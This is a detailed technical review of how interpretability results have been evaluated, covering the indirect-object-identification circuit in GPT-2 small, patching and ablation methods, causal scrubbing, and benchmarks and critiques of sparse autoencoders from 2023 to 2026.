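A language model gives each possible next token (a word or part of one) a score called a logit, then converts the logits $z$ into probabilities $p$. The difference between two logits shows how strongly the model prefers one token to the other:

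$$z_{\text{Mary}} - z_{\text{John}} = \ln \frac{p(\text{Mary})}{p(\text{John})}$$

Across 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small's logit for the right name was on average 3.56 higher than its logit for the wrong one, which makes the right name about 35 times as likely. The right name had the higher probability of the two in 99.3% of the sentences. But its average probability was only 49%, since other words, such as "the", can also come next.

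The authors chose IOI partly because a simple procedure solves it: find all the names so far, discard any that appears twice, and output the one left. They called this "streetlight interpretability" because they had looked where they expected to see something, and they warned that IOI is probably easier to interpret than most of what a language model does.

### Tracing the answer backwards

GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and an MLP. An attention head moves information between positions in the text. At each position it forms a query, compares it with a key at every position up to that point, and copies information, called values, mostly from the positions whose keys match best. An MLP is a block of units that processes each position separately.

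Wang and colleagues looked for the important heads with path patching, a more selective form of activation patching:

1. Run the model on a normal sentence about Mary and John.
2. Run it on the same sentence with three unrelated names, so that there is no right answer.
3. Pick a head and a destination, such as the final logits. Run the normal sentence again, but let the destination receive the head's activation from the three-name sentence.
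4. Measure how far the logit difference falls.

Ordinary activation patching would also change what every other head receives from the chosen one. Path patching leaves the routes through other heads alone, so it measures only the direct effect on the destination. The authors started at the logits, found the heads that affected them most, then looked for the heads that affected those, and so on. They sorted the 26 heads into seven classes:

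- Three Name Mover Heads look back at the names from the end of the sentence and copy the one they attend to. On average, 59% of their attention goes to the right name.
- Two Negative Name Mover Heads do the reverse and lower the score of the name they attend to. The authors guessed that this stops the model from being overconfident.
- Four S-Inhibition Heads steer the Name Movers away from the subject. They mostly pass on where John first appeared in the sentence, and to a lesser extent the name itself.
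- Duplicate Token Heads, Induction Heads and Previous Token Heads, nine in all, detect that John has appeared before. A Duplicate Token Head looks from the second "John" to the first. An Induction Head looks at the word after the first "John", which a Previous Token Head has already marked.
- Eight Backup Name Mover Heads take over when the ordinary Name Movers stop working.

The researchers disabled all three Name Movers at once, expecting the model to fail, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. They then picked as "Backup Name Movers" the eight heads with the most direct influence on the output while the Name Movers were disabled. Only four of them behave much like Name Movers. Two attend equally to both names, one attends more to the first "John", and one seems to copy the subjects of clauses. The shared name therefore makes the eight heads sound more alike than they are.

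The authors describe their circuit as 1.1% of the model's pairs of heads and token positions. It also contains 26 of the model's 144 heads, or 18%. Both figures are correct, but a longer sentence has more token positions, which would lower the first percentage without changing the circuit. The circuit also depends on the MLPs, which the authors left switched on throughout. Without any MLPs after the first layer, the model couldn't do the task at all.

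### Three tests for a circuit

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria that a correct circuit should meet. Testing them requires running the circuit without the other heads, so they replaced the output of each of those heads with its average over three-name sentences from the same template. The average preserves that a name occurs at some position, but not which name it is. Let $F(M)$ be the average logit difference of the full model and $F(C)$ that of the circuit.

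Faithfulness requires the difference between the model's score on the task and the circuit's, $|F(M) - F(C)|$, to be small. The model scored 3.56 and the difference was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's score. This meaning of faithfulness is narrower than the usual one, because it covers whether the circuit does the task about as well as the model, but not whether it does so in the same way.

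Completeness requires the circuit and the model to stay similar when both lose the same heads. For every subset $K$ of the circuit,

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small. Suppose a model contains two separate mechanisms, either of which is enough to solve the task. A circuit with just one of them would be perfectly faithful. But if someone removes that mechanism from both, the circuit has nothing left while the model still works, and the gap shows that the circuit was incomplete.

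Minimality requires every head $v$ in the circuit to matter in at least one situation. There must be some set $K$ of other heads for which

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

is large, meaning that removing $v$ makes a difference once $K$ is gone. Every head passed, with an effect of at least 1% of the original logit difference. This is a lenient test, since the authors could choose a different $K$ for each head.

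The circuit did much worse on completeness. It looked complete when the authors removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads. But when they searched for the worst set by adding one head at a time, they found that removing the same heads from the circuit and the model could leave their logit differences up to 3.09 apart, or 87% of the original logit difference.

"Interpretability in the Wild" also tests a smaller, "naïve" circuit without the backup heads, the negative heads and a few others. This circuit's faithfulness gap was 0.1, and the full circuit's was 0.46. The paper calls these comparable, but 0.1 is clearly better, so anyone who judged by faithfulness alone would have chosen the circuit with less of the mechanism. The naïve circuit did worse than the full one when random sets or whole classes of heads were missing. On the worst sets, both circuits did about equally badly.

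One test in the paper doesn't depend on switching heads off. If the model finds the answer by detecting repeated names, then repeating Mary as well should make it produce more errors. The authors added a sentence about Mary, such as one about her having a good day, between the trip to the store and John's gift. The model then rated the wrong name as more likely 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence repeated John instead, the rate was 0.4%.

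This is good evidence because the prediction could easily have failed, but it doesn't fully support the three-step procedure. When both names are repeated, the procedure discards both and has nothing to output, yet the model still preferred the right name in more than three-quarters of the passages. A later forum post, *GPT-2′s IOI behavior is defined where the paper’s algorithm isn’t*, makes the same point, though its author asks whether they have misread the hypothesis. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that they didn't fully understand what happens in these passages, and that someone could have found such examples without knowing the circuit.

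### What one critical reviewer noticed

LawrenceC was helping the authors, so his praise for their toughest reviewer carries some weight. He was "honestly impressed" by the reviewer's original review and response to the rebuttal, and thought the objections were correct, mentioning two of them in particular.

The first was that the paper described its task wrongly. It said that sentences like the one about the store should be completed with "Mary", but its main measurement was whether "Mary" gets a higher score than "John", which is a much weaker requirement. If a model gives "the" a probability of 90%, "Mary" 6% and "John" 0.2%, the logit difference is 3.4, close to GPT-2 small's average, although the model would hardly ever output "Mary". The circuit therefore explains how GPT-2 small chooses between two names, but not why it predicts a name at all. As LawrenceC remembers it, the authors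 made this clear only near the end of the process, thanks to this reviewer.

The other objection concerned the use of an average logit difference, which can hide large errors on individual sentences.

The programme chairs also posted a comment, summarising the reviewers' main concerns as a thin limitations section and a few overstated claims. They asked for a "stronger and more critical limitation discussion" and said the authors should justify their claims and assumptions or stop overstating them, which would take substantial rewriting. LawrenceC says that the review process considerably toned down several strong claims, and that this was one reason he came to think better of academic peer review. Another researcher, who called this one of their favourite interpretability papers of 2022, found it hard to read and guessed that trying to satisfy peer review had made it worse.

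The reviewer could find the error in the task description without ground truth, by comparing the sentence that defined the task with the quantity in the results. The error was also easy to fix, unlike the missing control in the GANSpace paper, because it required rewording rather than a new experiment.

### Twenty-eight heads or 26

The authors posted a preprint at the start of November 2022, a few days before ICLR released its reviews, so the preprint shows the paper as it was before they had read any. ICLR let authors revise their papers until 18 November.

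The paper's introduction contains the definition that the reviewer objected to, in which a sentence "should be completed" with "Mary". It also gives the 99.3% and the 49%, from which an attentive reader could have spotted the problem. The discussion has one paragraph on limitations, which says that some components remain unexplained and that GPT-2 small is far smaller than the best models of the time. That paragraph omits the failed completeness search, which is reported prominently elsewhere in the paper.

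The abstract on ICLR's page for *Interpretability in the Wild* makes larger claims than the preprint. It gives the circuit 28 heads instead of 26 and says that the task "requires logical reasoning", a phrase missing from the preprint's abstract. The page probably still shows an early abstract, since the listing for a 2022 NeurIPS workshop version of the paper has the same wording and critical reviews are unlikely to have led the authors to claim more. If so, the authors had dropped the two heads and the phrase about logical reasoning before the reviews arrived, and the reviews did not prompt either change.

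According to both abstracts, the work provides evidence that a mechanistic understanding of large models is feasible. This is a broad conclusion to draw from one task, chosen because it was easy, in a model with 144 attention heads.

### When the averages agree

The reviewer's objection to the average is easiest to see with two prompts:

| | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Absolute error |
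|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Prompt 2 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Average | 3 | 3 | 3 |

This circuit's average equals the model's, so it gets a perfect faithfulness score. But it is wrong by 3 on each prompt, an error as large as the average, and it is most confident where the model is least confident. According to LawrenceC, the circuit in GPT-2 small does not score well on average absolute error, as opposed to the difference between the averages.

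He still thinks the average was the right choice. In his view, some of the variation between prompts is noise, which someone who wants to know why a model does well at a task needn't explain. But he adds that someone who wants to understand a model's failures has to explain more than its successes.

Some of the variation is clearly systematic. *GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI*, a forum post, describes running the model on all of the roughly nine million sentences that fit one family of the original templates. The model preferred the wrong name in 1.348% of them, or about 125,000 sentences, and the failures depended on the names. The post summarizes the result as "For Lisa, GPT-2 does not do IOI". A developer would want to know why the model fails for Lisa, but an average logit difference of 3.56 does not reveal the failure. In an online discussion of the paper, its authors accepted that the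 circuit was incomplete in this sense, because they had always averaged over the whole set of sentences. They suggested that meaning might also matter, since the recipient of a bone, for example, could well be a dog.

LawrenceC has a broader complaint about scores that report how much of a model's performance an explanation recovers. Language models are usually scored by their loss, measured in nats, where a lower number means better predictions. Suppose random guessing has a loss of 10 nats, the model has 2.1, and the part of the model that researchers have explained has 2.6. The explanation then recovers

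$$\frac{10 - 2.6}{10 - 2.1} \approx 93.7\%$$

of the performance. This sounds nearly complete. But a loss of 2.6 might be what a model a hundredth or a thousandth of the size achieves. Researchers could have explained only what tiny models can already do, and left out everything that makes the large one worth studying. The percentage looks good mainly because random guessing is so bad. LawrenceC made up the numbers to illustrate a problem with circuit research in general, and says it isn't specific to this paper.

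### Causal scrubbing

This paper directly inspired a stricter test called causal scrubbing, developed at Redwood Research, where all five authors worked. The researcher writes down a hypothesis about which information matters to each part of the circuit. The test then replaces any activations that are irrelevant under the hypothesis with activations from a different, randomly chosen input. If the hypothesis is right, the model should behave as before.

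Alexandre Variengien, one of the authors, ran this test on the circuit. He let information flow only along the connections drawn in the paper's diagram, and gave all other paths activations from a sentence with the same template but random names. In the first version, he allowed every MLP along those connections to work normally. In the second, he kept only the direct interactions between heads inside the circuit. The paper's own score is in the first row:

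| Test | Share of the logit difference kept |
|---|---|
| Average activations for heads outside the circuit | 87% |
| Causal scrubbing, with the MLPs working | 50% |
| Causal scrubbing, direct interactions only | 22% |

Variengien gave two reasons for the drop. First, activations from another sentence do more damage than averages because they contain specific but wrong names, while an average contains no particular name. Second, this test let two heads in the circuit exchange information only through the connections the authors had drawn, while the paper's test let them do so in any way the model allowed.

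The results also varied widely between prompts, with a standard deviation of 2.127 logits in both versions. If they roughly follow a bell curve, the scrubbed model gave the wrong name a higher probability in about a fifth of the sentences in the first version and a third in the second, while the intact model does so in fewer than one in a hundred. With 100 prompts, the sampling error on the two percentages is about six points, which is too small to explain why they are so far below 87%.

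Variengien concluded that the explanation was worse than the faithfulness score had suggested to him, but that the results were "not low enough to strongly question the claims from the paper". He still thought the circuit was one of the best small sets of paths for explaining the behaviour, but that many other paths matter and there is no short way to describe them. He is perhaps a little kind to the paper, which says that the circuit completes "the bulk of this task", because by the stricter tests it completes half or less. The ICLR reviewers could hardly have asked for this check, because the method came out of the work they were reviewing.

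### What takes the place of a missing head

Part of the gap between 87% and 50% comes from the choice of ablation, meaning what the researchers substitute for the output of a component they switch off. They had already run into this problem in an early version, where they substituted averages taken over normal IOI sentences. Every such sentence repeats a name, so the average output of a head that detects repetition still indicated that a name was repeated. Disabling those heads therefore seemed to make little difference, and the researchers could have concluded that the heads were unimportant. Averaging over three-name sentences instead fixed this. They had also tried replacing outputs with zero, but the results were noisy.

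A made-up example shows how much the choice can matter. A head outputs 4 for half of all prompts and 6 for the rest. The next layer computes $(h - 5)^2$ from the head's output $h$, so the result is always 1.

| Replacement for the head's output | Result |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| Zero | 25 |
| The average, 5 | 0 |
| The output from another prompt, 4 or 6 | 1 |

The head matters a great deal when measured by zero ablation, somewhat when its activation is replaced with the average, and not at all when its activation is replaced with one from another prompt. All three results are valid because each method measures something slightly different.

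Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal Ablation for Interpretability*, tried to settle which question researchers should ask when they ablate a component. They measure a component's importance by comparing the model's performance with the best it could achieve without that component. The researcher may change only the component's value, and the new value must contain no information about the input. In the example, setting the value to either 4 or 6 restores the correct result, so the head has no importance by this measure.

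Li and Janson distinguish total ablation, where the replacement is independent of the input, from partial ablation, where it can depend on the input. By this definition, the ablation used for the GPT-2 circuit was partial. The GPT-2 researchers deliberately computed a separate average for each template to keep the grammar intact while removing the names, so the replacement still carried information about the sentence's template. That is sensible for this task, but it makes the 87% hard to compare with a score from a study that used a different ablation.

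*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, a 2024 NeurIPS paper, questions the assumption behind all such scores. It treats the idea that language models implement their abilities in small subnetworks as a hypothesis that could be false, and cites the work on the circuit for indirect objects as an example of research that takes it for granted.

### The dispute over subspace patching

Patching can also be misleading when it works perfectly. A head or layer usually carries several kinds of information at once, and a researcher may want to replace only one of them, such as the position of a name. In subspace patching, the researcher picks a direction $v$ of length 1 and replaces only the part of the activation $h$ that lies along it with the corresponding part of $h_s$, the activation from another input:

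$$h' = h + (v \cdot h_s - v \cdot h)\,v$$

A method called distributed alignment search (DAS) finds such directions by training them until the replacement has the intended effect on the output.

In a paper accepted at ICLR 2024, Makelov and colleagues argued that this can produce an "interpretability illusion". A network with three hidden units shows the problem. It turns an input $x$ into the activations $(x, 0, x)$ and outputs $2h_2 + h_3$, which equals $x$. The first unit copies the input but has no connection to the output, the second is always zero, and the third carries the input to the output.

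Now the researcher patches along $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, which leaves out the third unit. If the original input is 1 and the other input is 5, the activations $(1, 0, 1)$ become $(3, 2, 1)$ and the output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. The patch does this by reading the value from a unit that the network never uses and writing it into one that is normally silent. Because the network also outputs 5 for an input of 5, it seems to keep its information about $x$ along $v$. Deleting the direction seems to confirm this wrong conclusion, because the output then falls to zero. But setting the first two units to zero doesn't change the output.

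Makelov and colleagues reported illusions of this kind in practice, including on the IOI task. In a 2024 reply, Wu and colleagues, several of whom had developed DAS, argued that such "illusions" are an inevitable and ordinary part of how networks represent things, and that even intuitively good explanations can meet the definition of one. They attributed the cases found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions, and ran further analyses of the IOI task. They still credited Makelov and colleagues' paper with moving the field forward.

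The two sides partly disagree about what a successful patch is supposed to prove. In the three-unit network, changing the activation along $v$ really can control the output, but the network doesn't normally carry its information along $v$. Wu and colleagues may well be right that networks have many such directions, but the more common they are, the less a successful patch reveals about what the network does when unpatched.

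### The circuit as a benchmark

The GPT-2 circuit and similar circuits that researchers had worked out by hand became standard test cases for new methods. One such method, an algorithm called ACDC, automates the search for the connections in a circuit. In a GPT-2 small circuit that compares numbers, ACDC picked 68 of 32,000 connections, all of which earlier researchers had found manually. This shows that the algorithm can save a lot of work. It is weaker evidence that the circuit is right, because both searches relied on patching and could share its errors.

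*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) objects that the original circuit was derived from prompts in only a few formats, which limits what researchers can learn if they aim to explain the full model. It therefore tests the circuit on prompts that break the assumptions of the three-step procedure.

*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for mechanistic interpretability, covers four tasks. Its creators chose IOI and arithmetic because researchers had studied them extensively, and two sets of multiple-choice questions because researchers had not. The IOI part has 40,000 examples. Researchers can develop their circuits on public data, then submit them for scoring on a private test set with names and objects that don't appear in the public one. This guards against circuits that work only for the names used to develop them. It can't show that a circuit that works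 on new names is the one the model uses, and there is still no known correct circuit for IOI in a real language model to compare it with.

The ambiguity that the ICLR reviewer noticed also remains in later work. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) studies why GPT-2 small gets some IOI prompts wrong. It reports an accuracy of 79.7% and describes roughly 80% as normal for this model, while Wang and colleagues had reported 99.3%. The two studies probably define accuracy differently. A model scores lower if the right name has to be its top prediction than if that name only has to be more likely than the other name. The difference matters for the 2026 study because a sentence that the model continues with "the" would be a failure by the first rule but could be a success by the second.

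A newer problem is that language models' training data includes descriptions of the circuit. Researchers now build AI agents to do interpretability research, and one obvious way to test an agent is to see whether it can rediscover a published result. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes a description of the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small generated by OpenAI's GPT-5. The description covers the Name Mover and S-Inhibition Heads and gives the layer and number of individual Induction Heads. It presents these as the heads reported in published work, which it wrongly credits to Anthropic instead of Redwood Research. An agent built on such a model could name the right heads without running any experiments on GPT-2 small.

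## How sparse autoencoders have been judged, 2023 to 2026

The GPT-2 circuit consists of attention heads, which are parts of the model that anyone can locate. Many researchers doubted that a model's own parts were the right units of explanation, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. According to a popular theory, the superposition hypothesis, a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in the space of activations. From 2023, researchers trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on language models to find those directions, often tens of thousands per layer.

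### How an SAE gets its features

An SAE takes a model's activations at one layer, a list of numbers $x$, and turns them into a much longer list $h$. It then tries to rebuild $x$ from $h$. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, give the basic version:

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E) \qquad\qquad \hat{x} = W_D h + b_D$$

Each entry of $h$ is the strength of one feature, and the matching column of $W_D$ is that feature's direction. Training adjusts the weights to minimise

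$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert h\rVert_1$$

The left term is the reconstruction error, and the right term is the sparsity penalty, which adds up the strengths of all the features and so pushes most of them to zero. The number $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. Without a penalty, the SAE could more or less copy $x$ into the longer list, which would be uninformative. Later designs enforce sparsity in other ways. TopK SAEs, for example, keep only the $k$ strongest features for each input.

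Because this formula does not refer to meaning, researchers interpret a feature afterwards by reading the texts on which it is strongest and naming what those texts have in common.

The formula can also favour features that no person would choose. Suppose a model represents "mammal" as the direction (1, 0) and "pig" as (0, 1). A text about dogs produces the activations (1, 0), and a text about pigs produces (1, 1), because pigs are mammals. Here are two dictionaries of features, each with directions of length 1, that rebuild both texts perfectly:

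| Features | Penalty for dogs | Penalty for pigs |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| (1, 0) and (1, 1)/√2 | 1 | √2 ≈ 1.41 |

Training produces the lower row because its penalty is smaller. In that row, the feature (1, 0) fires for dogs, cats and horses but not for pigs. Anyone who looked at its top examples would wrongly call it "mammals". Karvonen and colleagues call this problem feature absorption. They describe a feature that might fire on 95% of words starting with S and inexplicably miss the rest.

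Christopher Potts, a Stanford researcher and prominent critic of SAEs, explains in *Methodological disaster zone* (2026) that SAE features are not unique, even with perfect reconstruction and a fixed level of sparsity. Potts thinks that the more sparsity researchers insist on, the more interpretable the features will seem and the less trustworthy the SAE is likely to be.

Labeling a sparse autoencoder feature "mammals" implies that it fires on text about mammals, which researchers can test on new text. The label also implies that the model itself uses this feature as a unit when it computes, but researchers have no ground truth for checking that.

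### What the first papers offered

Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity* in 2023 on its own website, the Transformer Circuits Thread. Its researchers studied a language model with one layer and 512 neurons. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on activations from 8 billion data points, then examined one set of 4,096 features in detail. They presented the detailed cases as an existence proof that some features are specific causal units that don't correspond to neurons, and argued separately that the typical feature is interpretable. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, by Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, was the first conference paper to apply SAEs to language models in this way. ICLR accepted it for 2024.

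The most persuasive evidence was usually the examples that activated a feature most strongly. When Anthropic applied SAEs to Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024, the best-known feature fired on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and amplifying it made Claude bring up the bridge constantly. In *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, one outside reader praised the work but worried that naming features after their strongest examples gives "a false sense of security". The reader wrote that most of the time this feature is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge.

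Since nobody can label millions of features by hand, researchers had language models label them. EleutherAI, a research group, shows a model several texts with the most strongly activating words marked, such as "over the moon" and "till the cows come home", and asks what they have in common. A model then uses only the label to predict which new texts will activate the feature. Its accuracy is the feature's interpretability score.

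This test has some value, but overly broad labels can pass it. Suppose a feature fires only on the Golden Gate Bridge but is labeled "bridges". A typical test has 50 texts that activate the feature and 50 random ones. All 50 activating texts fit the label, so if only one random text mentions another bridge, the model still gets 99 out of 100 right.

The third kind of evidence was reconstruction. Researchers replace a layer's activations with the SAE's version and measure how much worse the model gets at predicting text:

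$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

$H_{\text{orig}}$ is the model's normal loss, $H^*$ is its loss when the SAE's reconstructions replace the activations, and $H_0$ is its loss when zeros replace them. LawrenceC's complaint about such percentages applies here too, since the model with zeros performs so badly that almost anything looks good by comparison. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE could reconstruct everything perfectly with only one active feature at a time. Such an SAE would explain nothing, because it would be a lookup table with an entry for every possible activation.

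### Reviews that did not turn up

Searches found no text from ICLR's reviews of Cunningham and colleagues' paper. They also found no review text for later SAE papers at ICLR and ICML, and no author's account of those reviews. Both conferences now publish the reviews of accepted papers, so this gap in the evidence doesn't mean that reviewers had nothing to say. Both conferences accepted papers that promoted SAEs and papers that criticised them, but we can't tell from those decisions what evidence the reviewers wanted.

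PREreview, a site where researchers post reviews of preprints, has a public review of InterPLM, which applied an SAE to a model of protein sequences. The reviewer writes that the authors "claim to extract biologically interpretable features" that correlate with known properties of the proteins. Biologists have already catalogued many such properties, so the authors could compare their features with something independent, which researchers studying language models can rarely do.

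Commenters on LessWrong, a forum where much SAE research appears, discussed Cunningham and colleagues' *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Directions*. One question, of the kind a reviewer might ask, was whether an older technique called independent component analysis would have done better with more data. The reply was that with more data it might beat the version in the paper, but it cannot find more directions than the activations have dimensions, and so would miss rare features.

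Potts criticises how the wider field formed its opinion of SAEs. From about May 2024 to March 2025, Potts writes, people treated interpretability and SAEs as the same thing, although no record of empirical success justified this. In this account, most negative evaluations had little effect until influential insiders began to criticise SAEs, and then opinion changed abruptly. In March 2025, an interpretability team at Google DeepMind published negative results and announced that it was giving SAE research a lower priority. Potts had a competing research programme to defend, but had made the same criticism publicly in August 2024, before it was common.

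### Eight metrics for 200 SAEs

Karvonen and colleagues built SAEBench because most papers on new SAE designs mainly reported how well they reconstructed activations at a given sparsity. They trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on two small language models and scored them in eight ways:

- Loss recovered, as defined above.
- Automated interpretability, the test in which a language model predicts activations from a label.
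- Sparse probing. Researchers pick the feature that best separates, say, positive from negative product reviews, and measure how well it classifies them alone.
- Feature absorption. They measure how often the main feature for a first letter fails on words that start with it while other features take over.
- RAVEL. They transfer feature values from "Tokyo" to "Paris". The model should now place Paris in Japan but still think that people there speak French.
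- Unlearning. They suppress features that fire on biology texts and check whether the model fails biology questions while keeping its other knowledge.
- Spurious correlation removal (SCR). They take a classifier that has learned to judge people's professions partly by gender, delete a few gender features and see whether it improves.
- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP). They delete the features tied to one class and check that only the classifier for that class gets worse.

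The old proxies predicted the other metrics poorly. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn broad and narrow features at the same time, reconstructed activations somewhat worse than the best designs but did best on five of the eight metrics at typical levels of sparsity. Increasing the number of features from about 4,000 to 65,000 improved reconstruction and automated interpretability but made absorption worse in every design. An author who reported only reconstruction and automated interpretability would have concluded that more features were better.

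Several of the new metrics have partial ground truth, because people know which texts are about sports or which words start with S. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that this ground truth covers only a small fraction of an SAE's features. They also report that methods without SAEs did better on several tasks, but they kept those tasks for variety.

ICML published SAEBench in 2025 and an audit of it, Chanin's *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, in 2026. Chanin checked how much each score changed when the same SAE was retested with a different random seed, whether scores tracked the ground truth on synthetic SAEs, and whether they distinguished earlier from later stages of training. Two metrics, SCR and TPP, failed more than one of these checks at their standard settings, and Chanin advises against using them. The remaining metrics were also noisier than researchers had assumed.

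This weakens the original findings, because SCR and TPP are two of the five metrics on which Matryoshka SAEs did best, and Karvonen and colleagues had singled out SCR as a metric that showed clear differences between designs. Chanin, who helped find these faults in SAEBench, was also one of its authors.

### A prompt beats a feature

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with much simpler methods. The researchers took 500 concepts from the automatic labels on existing SAE features for each of four layers in two versions of Gemma 2, Google's open language model. Another language model wrote texts containing each concept, so the researchers knew which texts were positive examples. Some negative examples were deliberately tricky, using a related word in a different sense.

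One half of the benchmark asks whether a method can detect the concept. Its score, the AUROC, is the chance that a random positive text gets a higher value than a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. The other half is steering, or making the model talk about the concept while it answers an unrelated request. A language model rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept ($c$), following the instruction ($i$) and fluency ($f$), and the overall score is the harmonic mean:

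$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

If any rating is 0, the overall score is 0.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |

LoRA trains a small set of extra weights, and Wu and colleagues introduced the ReFT-r1 method in the same paper. Difference in means is a very simple method that averages the activations on texts with the concept, subtracts the average on texts without it, and uses the result as a direction. It beat the SAEs at both tasks.

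The SAE-steered answers scored 0.165 on average. An answer with no 0 on any of its three ratings scores at least 1, so at least 83% of these answers got a 0 on one or more ratings.

Wu and colleagues partly blame the automatic labels, and the detection results support this. When they chose each feature using labelled examples instead of its automatic label, detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917. But this only brought the SAEs level with counting words, and it didn't improve steering. AxBench's ground truth also records which texts contain a concept, not which concepts the model uses, so it tests whether SAEs are useful more than whether they are correct.

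ICML made *AxBench* a spotlight paper in 2025. In this case, a largely negative result was no obstacle to recognition.

### The reply from Denmark

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) call their paper, *Steering LLMs?*, a partial rebuttal. They thought poor labels had hurt the SAEs' results, so they made new labels from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their own posts. They labeled a feature "baseball" if it was often active in posts with that tag and rarely in others. They did this for 11 sites, dropped rare tags and features that seemed to have little influence on the output, and kept the 50 best matches. Then they steered the larger Gemma model with those features and scored the answers by AxBench's rules.

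At several sites, the features steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but still not as well as a prompt. Jørgensen and Hansen consider the comparison with prompting a little unfair, since companies train these models to follow instructions. Their objection is reasonable if steering is meant to test an explanation, but not if it is meant to control a model.

A bigger problem is that Jørgensen and Hansen compare LoRA's score on the original AxBench concepts with SAE scores on Stack Exchange tags, which are simpler. Prompting also did better on the tags, and LoRA might have too if they had tested it. They also chose the features that best matched a tag, while Wu and colleagues had started from a list of concepts and taken whatever feature carried the label. When Jørgensen and Hansen tried 100 random features with the old labels, they got results much like those in AxBench. Together, the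 two papers suggest that SAEs contain some features that steer well, but that a randomly chosen labelled feature probably won't.

Jørgensen and Hansen also say that AxBench used one steering strength for all features, whereas they chose one for each. But Wu and colleagues wrote in AxBench that they had chosen the strength separately for every concept, so this can't explain the improvement.

The strongest claim in the reply is its suggestion that successful steering confirms a feature's "ground truth" label. Steering can show that pushing the activations in some direction makes the model write about baseball, for example, but as in the dispute over subspace patching, this doesn't show that the model normally uses that direction to represent baseball.

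Potts, who had co-written AxBench, answered with a rap, posted in June 2026, that has one verse against SAEs and another against Potts's own preferred methods. *Methodological disaster zone* is the annotated version of the lyrics. In the notes, Potts raises a serious objection to the new labels: the main selling point of SAEs was that they needed no supervision. Potts estimates that reproducing the Gemma SAEs would cost more than $200,000 in training compute alone, and argues that someone who has labelled examples anyway could train thousands of small supervised models for less.

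### Features that stay random

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (February 2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues returned to the question of whether SAEs find the right features. They tested this on synthetic data whose true features they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space to serve as the true features, and built each data point by adding about 20 of them. They then trained SAEs with also 3,200 features and a target of 20 active at a time, and counted a true feature as found if an SAE feature pointed in nearly the same direction.

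When all the true features were equally common, TopK found 99.9% of them, which shows that the task was possible. The other three designs found almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variation in the data. In a more realistic version, with some features far more common than others, all four designs explained about 71% of the variation. TopK found 43% of the features, and the others found 7% to 9%.

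Those last figures count every feature equally, which makes the results look worse than they are. The SAEs mostly found the common features, and in this experiment's distribution the most common 9% account for nearly 60% of all activity. The rarest feature appears about once in 300,000 data points. Missing rare features is still a problem for anyone who hopes to use an SAE to find a rare but dangerous behaviour.

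The researchers also trained SAEs on Gemma 2 while preventing parts of them from learning. This resembles the 2018 randomisation tests for saliency maps, except that the SAE is random here and the language model is not. In one version, the feature directions stay fixed at random values. In another, they can move, but only while their cosine similarity with their random starting points is at least 0.8. In a third, the weights that decide when each feature fires stay random. For one design, the results were:

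| | Variation explained | Sparse probing | Causal editing (RAVEL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near random | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Firing weights fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The SAE with nearly random directions scored 0.88 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained one. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that random baselines match trained SAEs, and that passing the standard tests is therefore not enough to show that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

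The conclusion about the tests is right, but "match" is too strong, because no single baseline matches the trained SAE on every metric. The abstract compares the trained SAE with whichever baseline did best on each metric, so its probing figure comes from the fixed directions and its editing figure from the nearly random ones. By the paper's own significance tests, the trained SAEs were better in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons.

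The "nearly random" features also had plenty of room to learn. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction at right angles to that starting point, whereas two random directions in this model's 2,304-dimensional activations typically have a similarity of about 0.02. When the directions were completely fixed, the causal editing score dropped from 0.72 to 0.55, so that metric does detect some learning at this layer. At a later layer, it barely distinguished the trained SAE, which scored 0.51, from the baselines, which scored between 0.49 and 0.51.

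Sparse probing had the weakest result, with completely random directions scoring 0.69 and trained ones 0.72. The researchers suggest that among tens of thousands of features, a few will match almost any concept by chance.

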